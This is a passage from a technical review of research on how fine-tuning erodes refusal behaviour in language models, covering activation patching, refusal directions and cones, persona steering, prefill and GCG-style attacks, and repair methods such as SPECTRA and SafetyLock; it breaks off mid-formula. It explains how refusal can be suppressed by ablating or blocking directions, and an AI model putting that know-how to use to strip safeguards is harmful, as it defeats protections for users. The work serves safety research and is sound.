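The effect also depended on which request the restored state came from. At layer 18, the model refused at least 90% of requests when the patch used the aligned model's state for the same request. It refused about half when the state came from a different harmful request, and at most 7% when it came from a harmless one. The patch was therefore not just triggering a stock refusal by disrupting the model.

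### Freezing the lower layers moves the damage

Freezing the lower layers might protect refusals if harmful fine-tuning works through those layers. The researchers froze each model's layers up to roughly the depth where patching had restored refusals, then repeated the training on 100 harmful examples. The refusal rate still fell to 4% or less in all six models. The table gives the *recovery depth*, the first measured layer at which patching restored at least half of the refusals, across three training runs.

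| Model | Number of layers | Recovery depth, all layers trained | Frozen layers | Recovery depth, only upper layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 0–17 | 27–28 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 32 | 15 | 0–15 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 15–18 | 0–16 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 19 | 0–20 | 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 31 | 0–31 | 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 36–40 | 0–39 | 43 |

The recovery depth had to rise somewhat, because the frozen layers are identical in both models and patching there changes nothing. But Llama's rose much further than necessary. Its first trainable layer was 18, yet restoring the aligned state at layers 18, 21 or 24 barely helped.

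This is the clearest case of a bypass. For any given request, the frozen model's activations up to layer 17 are identical to the aligned model's. The refusal direction and the projection onto it are therefore unchanged at layer 17, yet the model complies. The researchers did not track the projection above that layer, so the upper layers may have either cancelled the signal or stopped responding to it.

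Fewer refusals did not always mean more compliance. The researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't". When asked for a program to steal data from a company, one frozen-layer model replied that this "is highly illegal and unethical", which doesn't match any of the phrases. The safety classifier Llama Guard also rated some answers safe that contained no refusal phrase. Across the six models, the share of such answers rose from 7% to 30% with freezing.

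Harmful training on only the bottom four layers cut refusals to at most 32% in every model, and training only the top four removed most refusals in every model except OLMo-2-13B. Freezing the lower layers helped preserve refusals mainly when there was little harmful data. It kept Llama's refusals at 91% to 96% after training on five harmful examples, but the protection had collapsed by 25 examples.

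A repair that edits the weights has a similar weakness. Removing the largest components of the weight update restored most refusals in four models. But ordinary changes to the training made the repair less effective in Llama, and an attacker who knew about it could defeat it.

### A persona that blocks refusal late in the network

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) produced something like a bypass without fine-tuning. They computed a direction for a "compliant" persona by contrasting instructions to share information freely with instructions to withhold it. Adding this direction at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B cut refusals from 97.4% to 1.6%. They then also added the refusal direction at different layers.

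| Intervention | Llama-3.1-8B refusals | Qwen2.5-7B refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona, plus refusal at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona, plus refusal at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona, plus refusal at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona blocks the expression of refusal in the late layers without changing how the model computes it. In support of this, removing the persona direction at layer 22 brought Llama's refusals back to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there had no effect.

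The failure of the early addition is less convincing. The early addition is made at layer 14 and the persona enters at layer 20, so the persona can act on whatever the early addition produced. The two directions also point slightly against each other (a cosine of −0.18 in Llama), so adding a large amount of the persona direction subtracts some of the refusal signal.

After the early addition, Llama Guard rated 98% of Llama's answers unsafe, but a judge that measured usable harmful information gave them an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3. Zhong and Li suspect that early addition causes a separate failure.

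The study shows that something other than the refusal signal can stop a model from refusing, and that whether an intervention works can depend on the layer where it is applied. It gives no evidence that fine-tuning creates a compliant persona of this kind.

### Why the studies disagree on depth

*When Safety Routing Breaks* places the switch in the last layers, while *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reports that patching from about the middle of Llama can restore refusals. Both papers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or a version of it, but their patches differ so much that both results could be true of the same model.

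The most important difference is probably which tokens they restored to their aligned activations. Patching every token removes interference from unpatched tokens, and repeating the patch throughout the answer prevents the model from returning to compliance after its first word begins a refusal. The larger patch would probably succeed at a shallower layer even if nothing else differed.

The training also differed, since one study used full fine-tuning on benign data and the other used LoRA on harmful data. Even among the runs on harmful data, Llama's average recovery depth rose from 38% of the way through the network with five examples to 53% with 100.

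Different benign datasets may also change activations at different depths. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that activations changed most in layers 28 to 32 after training on code or finance, but in layers 18 to 22 after training on medical data. Overall similarity to the original activations stayed above 0.988, which the paper interprets as a sign that the failure lies at the output. But a measure of overall similarity can easily miss a change along one direction among thousands, so the results are better evidence that depth varies with the data than that refusal fails at the output.

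Restoring a whole state is also a much stronger intervention than restoring one direction. In one of the harmful Llama runs, patching the full state at layer 26 brought refusals to 95%, while restoring only the direction along which the two models' states differed most brought them to 3%. But in OLMo-2-13B at layer 22, both patches restored every refusal. The early failure in Zhong and Li's experiment, which added a single direction, therefore doesn't conflict with successful full-state patches at a similar depth.

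Recovery depth is also not the same thing as the depth where the damage happened. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, ran the opposite experiment on six pairs of base and chat models, copying the base model's state into the chat model at every token. The chat models' refusal rates fell halfway to the base model's level at depths ranging from 31% of the network in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B to 88% in a version of Tulu-3-8B.

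They warn that such a reversal could mean either that the relevant training changes lie below the patched layer or that the layers above it cannot overcome the state they receive. Distinguishing between these explanations requires patching in the other direction as well, and Sharma and Trivedi found that some behaviours need many more fine-tuned layers to install than to remove.

Fine-tuning may interrupt the refusal signal at different layers, depending on the data and on which weights are trained. In the aligned models in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, removing the refusal direction at the final layer alone was enough to eliminate refusals. The signal therefore has to reach the output, and training can interrupt it almost anywhere along the way.

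The missing experiment for benign fine-tuning is to patch the aligned model's full state, at every token, into a model like the one in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. If patching at a middle layer restored refusals, the later layers would still be able to act on the aligned state, as they were after harmful LoRA training. If patching restored refusals only at the last few layers, the case for a bypass would be much stronger.

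## When refusal depends on more than one direction

The class gap is an average over many harmful requests, so if different requests trigger refusal through different directions, the gap mixes those directions. Its angle can then change even if no refusal direction has moved, or stay the same even if the model has lost one.

Suppose an aligned model has two perpendicular refusal directions, $u$ and $v$. Each harmful request has a projection of 12 on one direction and 0 on the other, and harmless requests have projections of 0 on both. The model refuses when the two projections add up to more than 6. If five in six harmful test requests have their projection of 12 on $u$, the class gap (the mean projection of harmful requests minus that of harmless ones) is 10 on $u$ and 2 on $v$.

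| Model | Harmful requests that use $u$, $v$ | Class gap | Cosine with original | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 5/6, 1/6 | (10, 2) | 1 | All |
| Weights swapped | 1/6, 5/6 | (2, 10) | 0.38 | All |
| $v$ lost | 5/6, none | (10, 0) | 0.98 | Five in six |

After the swap, the gap has turned by 67 degrees and its projection on the original direction has fallen to 38% of its old value. This could be mistaken for weaker refusal, but the model refuses as reliably as before. When $v$ disappears, the change in direction is so small (a cosine of 0.98) that it could be mistaken for noise, although the model now answers every request whose refusal depended on $v$. Comparing the planes that the directions span would avoid both mistakes.

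How much this matters depends on whether real models have several refusal directions. They seem to, but one direction can account for most of a model's refusal behavior on harmful requests.

### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of by averaging activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Another loss term kept the answers to harmless requests unchanged when they removed the vector.

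They then extended the search from single directions to whole regions. A *refusal cone* with $N$ dimensions contains every combination

$$r = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \lambda_j b_j, \qquad \lambda_j \ge 0,$$

of $N$ basis vectors at right angles to each other, and every direction in it should control refusal. The weights can't be negative, because subtracting a basis vector could work against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone worked less well as its dimension grew, especially in small models.

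Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Removing $r$ from an activation leaves its projection on a perpendicular direction $v$ unchanged at that layer, but later layers take the altered activation as input. In Gemma 2 2B, removing an optimised direction perpendicular to the class gap also weakened the class-gap signal in later layers. So Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions that could each be removed without changing the others' signal at any layer. They found several, each less effective than the last. Removing four or more together from Gemma 2 2B produced more harmful answers than removing the class-gap direction did.

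This shows that many directions *can* control refusal, but not that the model normally uses them. The search trained every direction on the same target answers, generated by running the model with its class-gap direction removed or added. Wollschläger and colleagues did show that text can suppress one of the independent directions, using optimised suffixes that got harmful answers to 36% of requests. But the optimisation also rewarded compliance directly, so suppressing the direction may not be why the suffixes worked.

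In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how training Llama 3 8B to refuse jailbreaks shifted its activations. They found that a dominant direction governed refusal. Smaller directions perpendicular to it represented features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories, and strengthened or weakened the dominant one. In a model like this, fine-tuning could weaken refusals of role-play jailbreaks by changing one of the smaller directions, with little effect on the overall cosine similarity between the refusal directions before and after fine-tuning.

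### How far one direction goes

Directions for different kinds of refusal can differ a lot within one model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Some of the difference is probably noise, since each direction came from only 32 requests per class. These differences are another reason to use the same requests for the aligned and fine-tuned models.

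Although the 11 directions differ, adding any of them had much the same effect. At the highest strength reported for Gemma, the model refused at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers added. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model worded its refusals. Refusal rates this close to 100% could hide other differences, but Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off across directions at lower strengths.

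Removing the directions showed the differences between them more clearly. In Gemma, removing a direction computed from one kind of refusal eliminated at most 14% of the model's refusals of harmful requests, while removing one computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds eliminated 81%. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and found a small core of features common to many kinds of refusal and many others tied to particular styles or topics. A direction computed from varied requests is therefore a safer choice for tracking refusal through fine-tuning.

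One direction may be enough to control refusal when a model refuses only harmful requests. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, added and removed subspaces of one to five dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. A single dimension controlled these refusals almost as well as several did, and different ways of choosing that dimension worked. This is compatible with refusal cones, since a cone may contain many directions that are each sufficient. But when the models were instructed to refuse everything, even five dimensions did not give reliable control.

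*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) also reports one direction that matters much more than the rest. Removing the other directions was far less effective when this one was left in place. Adding it to Qwen 3 8B produced refusals, but adding the next most important direction did so for only some sentences before the output turned to nonsense. The paper does not rule out an implementation error as the cause of this difference.

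Kwon (2026) concludes in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* that the decision to refuse is spread over several directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but not in SmolLM2-1.7B. Kwon used a *prefill attack*, which forces the model's answer to begin with chosen words. When Qwen had to begin with "I understand you're asking", it refused 41 harmful requests and complied with 29. The difference between the average activations of the two groups predicted the outcome with an AUROC of at most 0.73, compared with about 0.85 for a linear probe. Adding this difference to the activations restored no refusals under a stronger attack. In SmolLM2, the probe did no better than the difference in averages.

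But a linear probe also reads a single direction, the one its weights define. Its advantage shows that the difference in means was not the best direction for reading the decision, but the decision may still depend on only one. In another experiment, Kwon also used a single vector, the average difference between ordinary refusals and attacked answers. Adding it to the early part of the response restored 74% of refusals on new requests, while a random vector of the same length restored none.

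### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the reasoning can also contribute to the refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally refuses. They subtracted the refusal direction and varied how they treated the reasoning.

| Refusal direction subtracted? | Reasoning | Compliance |
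|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten during the intervention | 94% |
| No | Copied from the rewritten version | 48% |

The last row is the clearest evidence because only the reasoning changed, with no direct edits to the activations. Yang and colleagues also argue that the original reasoning rebuilds the refusal signal, since compliance rose from 39% to 70% without that reasoning. But they didn't test skipping the reasoning without subtraction, so some of the rise could come from skipping the reasoning alone.

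The first sentence of a model's reasoning can be enough to determine whether it refuses. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) asked the same DeepSeek model for help with identity theft and made its reasoning start in different ways. The model refused all 15 times when its reasoning began by noting that "someone is asking me" how to do this, but almost always complied when it began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might". They chose their examples from requests where the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning, so the opening will matter less for many other requests.

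Across four reasoning models, holding the reasoning fixed made the final answers to a request much more consistent. Removing a refusal direction increased compliance in all four, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%.

A reasoning model has not yet written any of its reasoning at the template's last token. Fine-tuning could therefore weaken refusals by changing how the reasoning begins, even if the projection at that token barely changed. To check this, one could give the aligned and fine-tuned models the same reasoning and see whether their answers still differ.

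### A refusal cone before and after fine-tuning

Asif and Amiri measured a whole refusal cone as fine-tuning weakened refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their detailed measurements use ReFT, which freezes the model's weights and learns small edits to its activations. They report the same trends with LoRA.

They began with four perpendicular directions, $B_0 = [b_1, \dots, b_4]$, that span the aligned model's refusal cone. For a harmful request with activation $h$, the coordinates along these directions are $z = B_0^{\top}h$, and the size of the projection is $\lVert z\rVert$. The *alignment* is the cosine between the activation and its projection on the subspace, which simplifies to

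$$\frac{h^{\top}B_0B_0^{\top}h}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert B_0B_0^{\top}h\rVert} = \frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

To see whether the subspace itself had moved, Asif and Amiri computed a new set of directions $B_t$ at each checkpoint and measured the *drift*,

$$1 - \frac{1}{k}\lVert B_0^{\top}B_t\rVert_*,$$

where $k$ is the number of directions. The norm adds up the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces, after matching their directions as closely as possible. Drift is 0 if the subspaces are identical and 1 if they are at right angles.

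| Checkpoint | Projection size | Alignment | Drift | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 23% |
| 700 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 41% |

Activations on harmful requests moved out of the original subspace, but their length changed by only about 2%. Projection size and alignment therefore fell almost in step, so the two declines are a single finding. The table is for layer 16, where the drift was largest.

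Drift would handle the two-direction example better than a single cosine does. It would be 0 after the weights swapped, and about 0.5 after the model lost $v$. But because drift is an average, a value of 0.31 could result from all four directions turning by 46 degrees, or from three turning by 23 degrees and the fourth disappearing. Reporting the four angles separately would distinguish these cases.

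Asif and Amiri also checked whether activations were being squeezed towards the edge of the cone, where at least one coordinate is zero. They converted the coordinates into shares,

$$p_j = \frac{|z_j|}{\sum_i |z_i|},$$

and measured how evenly these were spread. The average shares were almost equal in the aligned model (0.24 to 0.26) but ranged from 0.14 to 0.46 after fine-tuning. The largest share in each activation rose from 0.31 to 0.53 on average, and the entropy, which is highest when all shares are equal, fell from 1.384 to 1.252.

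These figures can't all be right. If the largest of four shares averages 0.53, the average entropy can't exceed 1.21, even if the other three shares are equal. Taking absolute values also removes the sign, so a coordinate that flipped from supporting refusal to opposing it would look the same as one that hadn't. The measurements suggest that one direction came to dominate, but they don't establish how close the activations got to the cone's edge.

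A larger doubt is whether the four directions are specific to refusal. An alignment of 0.91 means that they account for about 83% of an activation's squared length, whereas four random directions among 4,096 would account for about 0.1%. They probably include large components common to all requests. The analysis had no harmless requests whose activations could be subtracted to remove those components, so part of the fall in alignment could be a general change in the activations.

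They report attack success but no cone measurements for the other four models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. After LoRA training on ten harmful examples, all five models complied with 69% to 74% of AdvBench requests. After LoRA training on the maths problems in GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B complied with 42% and Llama with 36%. Cao and colleagues found that training on GSM8K left the same Llama model's refusals largely intact, so a dataset's effect evidently depends on how the training is done.

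Asif and Amiri's method, RefusalGuard, penalises the part of each learned edit that lies in the original refusal subspace. With this penalty, Llama ended with a projection size of 0.90, a drift of 0.11 and an attack success rate of 12%.

### The objection from weight space

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (earlier titled *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) dispute that safety has its own subspace. Most of their evidence comes from weight changes in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and found the directions that accounted for most of the difference. If these directions were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should depend on them more than useful fine-tuning does.

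Any update along these directions seems to have a large effect. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of a later weight update that lay along them, maths training improved accuracy more than it did with random directions, and harmful training made answers more harmful. They then trained on maths data mixed with 20% harmful examples and removed the same directions from the update. Harmfulness fell about as much as it did when they removed random directions, while maths accuracy fell faster.

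This is good evidence against repairs that filter weight updates through such a subspace, but it says much less about refusal directions in activations. If training changes a weight matrix by $\Delta W$, and that matrix writes to the residual stream, the immediate change in the projection on a refusal direction $\hat r$ is

$$\hat r^{\top}\Delta W x,$$

where $x$ is the matrix's input. This depends on the input as well as on the update. Two updates could lie in the same weight subspace and still have opposite effects on harmful requests. Very different updates could also produce the same change in projection.

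Arditi and colleagues' permanent edit, which removes the refusal direction from the weights, is a selective linear edit. Ponkshe and colleagues did not find one among the largest directions of an alignment update, so looking only at those directions can miss such edits.

They also directly compared activations on maths prompts and two sets of harmful prompts. At the last generated token, the main directions of variation overlapped heavily, and the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts. But classes can share most of their variation and still be easy to separate. For example, if two classes share 50 main directions and each has one of its own, their overlap score is 50/51, or 0.98, but a linear classifier could tell them apart using the directions they don't share.

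## Adding the original direction back to the fine-tuned model

If fine-tuning has weakened the refusal signal but left the later layers able to respond to it, adding the original direction back should make the model refuse again, and it often does. The repair also takes little compute, because it needs no further training and a direction computed once on the aligned model can be reused for many fine-tuned versions of it. But these experiments are weaker evidence about what fine-tuning did than they appear to be, because most of them do more than return the signal to its old level, and many of the repaired models had never stopped refusing plain harmful requests.

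### The experiment and its main side effect

The experiment uses activation addition to add the aligned model's refusal direction to the fine-tuned model's activations. The experimenter has to choose the layer and tokens at which to add the direction, and how strongly to add it. The strength needs the most care, because too little changes nothing and too much makes the model refuse everything.

So the experimenter has to count both refusals of harmful requests and *false refusals*, which are refusals of harmless ones. The choice of harmless requests affects the result, because a model that has become too cautious may still answer everyday instructions. Nguyen and colleagues use 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that are worded alarmingly, which makes them more likely to expose such a model.

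The shrunken model from the earlier worked example shows why false refusals are hard to avoid. Its harmful requests project 4 on average instead of 10, its harmless ones project 0, both scatter with a standard deviation of 2, and the model refuses above 5. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, adding the same amount to every request has these effects:

| Model | Amount added | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
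|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0 | 99% | 1% |
| Shrunken | 0 | 31% | 1% |
| Shrunken | 3 | 84% | 16% |
| Shrunken | 6 | 99% | 69% |

Adding the direction shifts harmful and harmless requests by the same amount, so it doesn't separate them. Multiplying the projection doesn't separate them any better. A factor of 2.5 brings the average harmful request back to 10 but also increases the spread, and the model still refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones, the same as after an addition of 3. A better result requires information that this projection has lost, either from other directions or from the aligned model's activation for the same request.

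### SPECTRA: writing the direction into the weights

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* proposes a repair called SPECTRA. The researchers tested it on five public models that other people had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance, three from Llama-2-7B-Chat and two from Gemma-2-9B. SPECTRA edits the matrices through which attention and the MLP write to the residual stream at one layer. For such a matrix $W$, the new version is

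$$W' = W + \alpha\, r\,r^{\top}\Pi W,$$

where $r$ is the aligned model's refusal direction, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $\Pi$ is a projection onto the outputs that matter most on harmful requests. To find $\Pi$, the researchers run harmful requests through the fine-tuned model, collect the matrix's outputs, and keep the $\rho$ directions that account for most of them. (If $U$ holds these directions as columns, $\Pi = UU^{\top}$.)

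The edit is equivalent to an activation addition whose strength depends on the input. If $y = Wx$ is the old output for an input $x$, the new output is

$$W'x = Wx + \alpha\, r\,r^{\top}\Pi W x = y + \left(\alpha\, r^{\top}\Pi y\right) r .$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so the edit adds a multiple of $r$. The researchers expect this number to be large for harmful requests and close to zero for harmless ones, because the outputs for harmless requests should lie mostly outside the subspace that $\Pi$ keeps.

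The subspace is too large for that to be the whole explanation. It has 2,096 of 4,096 dimensions in two of the Llama models and 3,096 in the third, so even a random vector would keep about half or three-quarters of its squared length when projected onto it. More of the selectivity probably comes from $r^{\top}y$, the amount that the layer already writes along the refusal direction. SPECTRA mainly amplifies this amount, so the edit does little where the amount is zero and can push the model further from refusing where it is negative. Ordinary activation addition, by contrast, pushes towards refusal whatever the input.

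The strengths, which run from 0.01 to 0.1, are hard to interpret. If the direction had length 1, even the largest strength would raise the layer's contribution by only about 10%. But the formula seems to use the class gap without scaling it to length 1, in which case the amplification is $\alpha$ times the gap's squared length.

### The original direction against the re-estimated one

Before choosing this design, the researchers compared directions on the medical Llama model, using the same edit without $\Pi$. Their search had found the original direction at layer 14 and the template's last token, and the fine-tuned model's re-estimated direction at layer 13, four tokens earlier. They tried both directions at both layers, along with the difference between the two directions.

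The table shows how often GCG succeeded. This attack uses the model's weights to search for a suffix that makes the model comply. Without any edit, it succeeded 31% of the time.

| Direction | Edit at layer 13 | Edit at layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 20% |
| Re-estimated | 25% | 27% |
| Re-estimated minus original | 4% | 18% |

At layer 13, the original direction worked far better than the re-estimated one. This counts against the idea that later layers had switched to responding to the new direction. But each direction came from a different token, so the comparison mixes the effect of fine-tuning with ordinary differences between tokens. Adding the difference between the two directions worked as well against GCG as adding the original, although it made the model slightly more compliant on plain requests (3% instead of 0%). The researchers don't report a run with a random direction,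 which would have shown how much of the benefit depends on choosing the right one. The jump from 4% to 20% between neighbouring layers suggests that either the edit is very sensitive to the choice of layer or the attack is noisy.

#### Where the signal was lost

The researchers then used 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests to look for the cause. Fine-tuning had reduced the separation $d'$ along the original direction, the re-estimated direction, and a third direction that they computed on half the requests and tested on the other half. The loss of separation was therefore not specific to the original direction.

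They also measured how much layer 13 writes along each direction on harmful requests, which is the average of $r^{\top}Wx$, summed over attention and the MLP. It had fallen by about a quarter. With $A$ for the aligned model and $F$ for the fine-tuned one, the fall splits into two parts:

$$r^{\top}W_A x_A - r^{\top}W_F x_F = r^{\top}(W_A - W_F)\,x_F + r^{\top}W_A\,(x_A - x_F).$$

The first part on the right comes from changes to the layer's own weights, and the rest from changes in its input. Almost all of the fall came from the input. Earlier layers were passing on less of the signal, and the edit at layer 13 made up for it. Cao and colleagues also found that the signal begins to weaken well before the last layers.

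However, Cao and colleagues saw a loss of about a quarter in the models that kept their refusals, where the distance between the classes fell to 0.74 of its aligned value. The medical Llama model fits that group, since it complied with none of 100 plain harmful requests. The diagnosis therefore applies to a model that still refuses but has a weaker signal, and the cause may be different in a model that has stopped refusing.

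Both directions had lost about the same amount, so the weakening can't explain why the original direction worked better. The researchers attribute its advantage to selectivity. At the template's last token, the edit along the original direction had a much larger effect on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The contrast was weak along the re-estimated direction. Four tokens earlier, neither direction was selective. The original direction may therefore have succeeded partly because of the token it came from.

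### How much refusal SPECTRA restores

The table gives attack success rates before and after SPECTRA. The plain requests come from AdvBench. GPTFuzz varies known jailbreak prompts, and TAP has another model refine a request until the target complies. The last column uses harmful requests from the model's own field.

| Model | Plain requests | GCG | GPTFuzz | TAP | Own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
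| Llama-2, medicine | 0% → 0% | 31% → 6% | 8.8% → 0% | 22% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama-2, law | 0% → 0% | 66% → 43% | 15% → 13% | 58% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama-2, finance | 0% → 0% | 62% → 47% | 7.8% → 7.8% | 28% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 1% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 68.6% → 7.0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma-2, finance | 21% → 0% | 66% → 1% | 64.7% → 0% | 8% → 10% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

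Before the repair, four of the five models still refused nearly every harmful request made without an attack, so much of the improvement is in resistance to attacks. The table also leaves out the original chat models, and the GCG attack may have worked on them too. If so, SPECTRA made some models harder to attack than the originals, which is useful but goes beyond restoring what fine-tuning weakened.

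The edit restored lost refusals most clearly in the Gemma finance model. That model complied with 72% of 142 harmful finance requests before the edit and 7% after, and its compliance with plain requests fell from 21% to zero. It also lost the most general ability, with its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, falling from 91% to 86%. The Llama finance model improved clearly only against TAP and GCG.

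The researchers tuned the strength and the subspace size for each model, and they don't describe using a separate set of requests for the tuning. The results may therefore be somewhat better than a developer would get on a new model.

#### False refusals

The researchers compared false refusals under SPECTRA and five other methods on 1,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca. Ordinary activation addition raised the false refusal rate by 94.0 percentage points on average, so the models refused nearly everything. CAST, which adds a direction only when a request matches a stored pattern, raised it by 61.9 points. Methods that change the weights raised it less, by 20.1 points for Steer2Edit, 15.0 for SafeMERGE and 7.5 for ROSI. SPECTRA raised it by 0.2 points on average and by 1.3 at most.

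The contrast doesn't establish which method offers the best trade-off. A rise of 94 points shows that the strength was far too high for practical use, though Arditi and colleagues had deliberately used similarly large additions. A fair comparison would lower each method's strength until all of them stopped the same share of harmful requests, and then count false refusals. This comparison doesn't include attack success rates for the other methods.

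The test was also an easy one for SPECTRA. Four of the five models probably still separated harmful from harmless requests well, and in such models adding a small amount of the direction can strengthen refusal without affecting ordinary instructions. The harmless examples used to compute the direction came from Alpaca as well. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a harder test.

### One adapter for many fine-tuned models

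The repair in *Safety Direction Adapter* avoids tuning for each model. Its researchers compute a direction $v$ of length 1 from the official chat model and add

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,v^{\top}W$$

to the matrices that write to the residual stream. This multiplies whatever each matrix writes along $v$ by $1+\lambda$. In the main version, every layer has its own direction, and $\lambda$ is 0.2 for small models and 0.4 for large ones. The result is a small file that works like a LoRA adapter and that anyone can attach to any fine-tuned model from the same family.

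They applied it to the public models whose cosines they had measured, including the larger ones. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 100. The safety score rises as a model complies with fewer harmful requests, and the other score rises as it answers more harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous.

| Family | Safety: chat model | Safety: fine-tuned → repaired | Harmless answered: chat model | Harmless answered: fine-tuned → repaired |
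|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8 models) | 55.8 | 50.9 → 59.3 | 27.4 | 30.0 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4 models) | 64.0 | 64.7 → 68.2 | 46.4 | 26.3 → 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4 models) | 64.6 | 66.0 → 67.2 | 35.1 | 31.3 → 26.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4 models) | 55.0 | 52.7 → 58.3 | 44.6 | 41.1 → 33.5 |

Safety and refusals of harmless requests both increased in every family. In the Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B families, the fine-tuned models were on average no less safe than the chat model, so the adapter had no average safety loss to repair. A stronger version, with one direction in all layers and $\lambda = 1$, raised the small Qwen models' safety by 12.2 points, but they then answered only 4.6% of the harmless requests.

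Gains of a few points could also be due to the scoring method. In the small models, scoring with only one of the three AI judges can turn an average safety gain into a loss.

The adapter's effect depended heavily on which harmless examples were used to compute the direction. The main version used prompts from the same collections as the tests, including harmless requests that sound dangerous. With ordinary Alpaca instructions instead, the adapter's effect on the share of harmless requests answered changed from a 4.8-point drop to a 1.2-point rise in one Llama model, Vikhr-Instruct. In the Qwen model trained on harmful data, it changed from a 4.2-point drop to a 4.5-point rise, though the safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6. This is probably because the chat models refuse many of the harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the average activation for those requests already contains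 some refusal and differs less from the average for harmful ones.

#### Directions inside attention heads

An earlier method applied the same idea to individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, took directions from an aligned model and added them to the outputs of the heads whose activations best separated safe from unsafe answers, 24 of them in Llama-3-8B. Each direction was the average difference in a head's activations between safe and unsafe answers, whereas the refusal direction is computed from differences between requests.

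The method, SafetyLock, reduced attack success in fine-tuned models from 54.2% to 0.03% in the paper's main result, while the response rate on general tasks fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the directions surviving fine-tuning. In one head, which they picked because it was the most effective, the shift from unsafe to safe answers looked nearly the same before and after several kinds of fine-tuning, including harmful training. This is evidence, for that head only, that the direction did not rotate.

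SafetyLock did worse when *Safety Direction Adapter* tested it on its eight small Llama models. It raised safety by 5.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the paper's own adapter, and reduced the share of harmless requests answered by 13.8 points, compared with 2.1. The paper used one fixed strength for all eight models and a harder set of harmless requests, which probably explains some of the difference. RESTA, which doesn't use a refusal direction, adds the weight difference between an aligned model and a deliberately unaligned copy. It raised safety by 5.9 points and the share of harmless requests answered by 1.6 points.

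### Getting a direction from a model that no longer refuses

Someone who has only the fine-tuned model can't compute the original direction. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, found a way to get a usable direction from such a model. Their edit, ROSI, changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat r\,\bar w^{\top},$$

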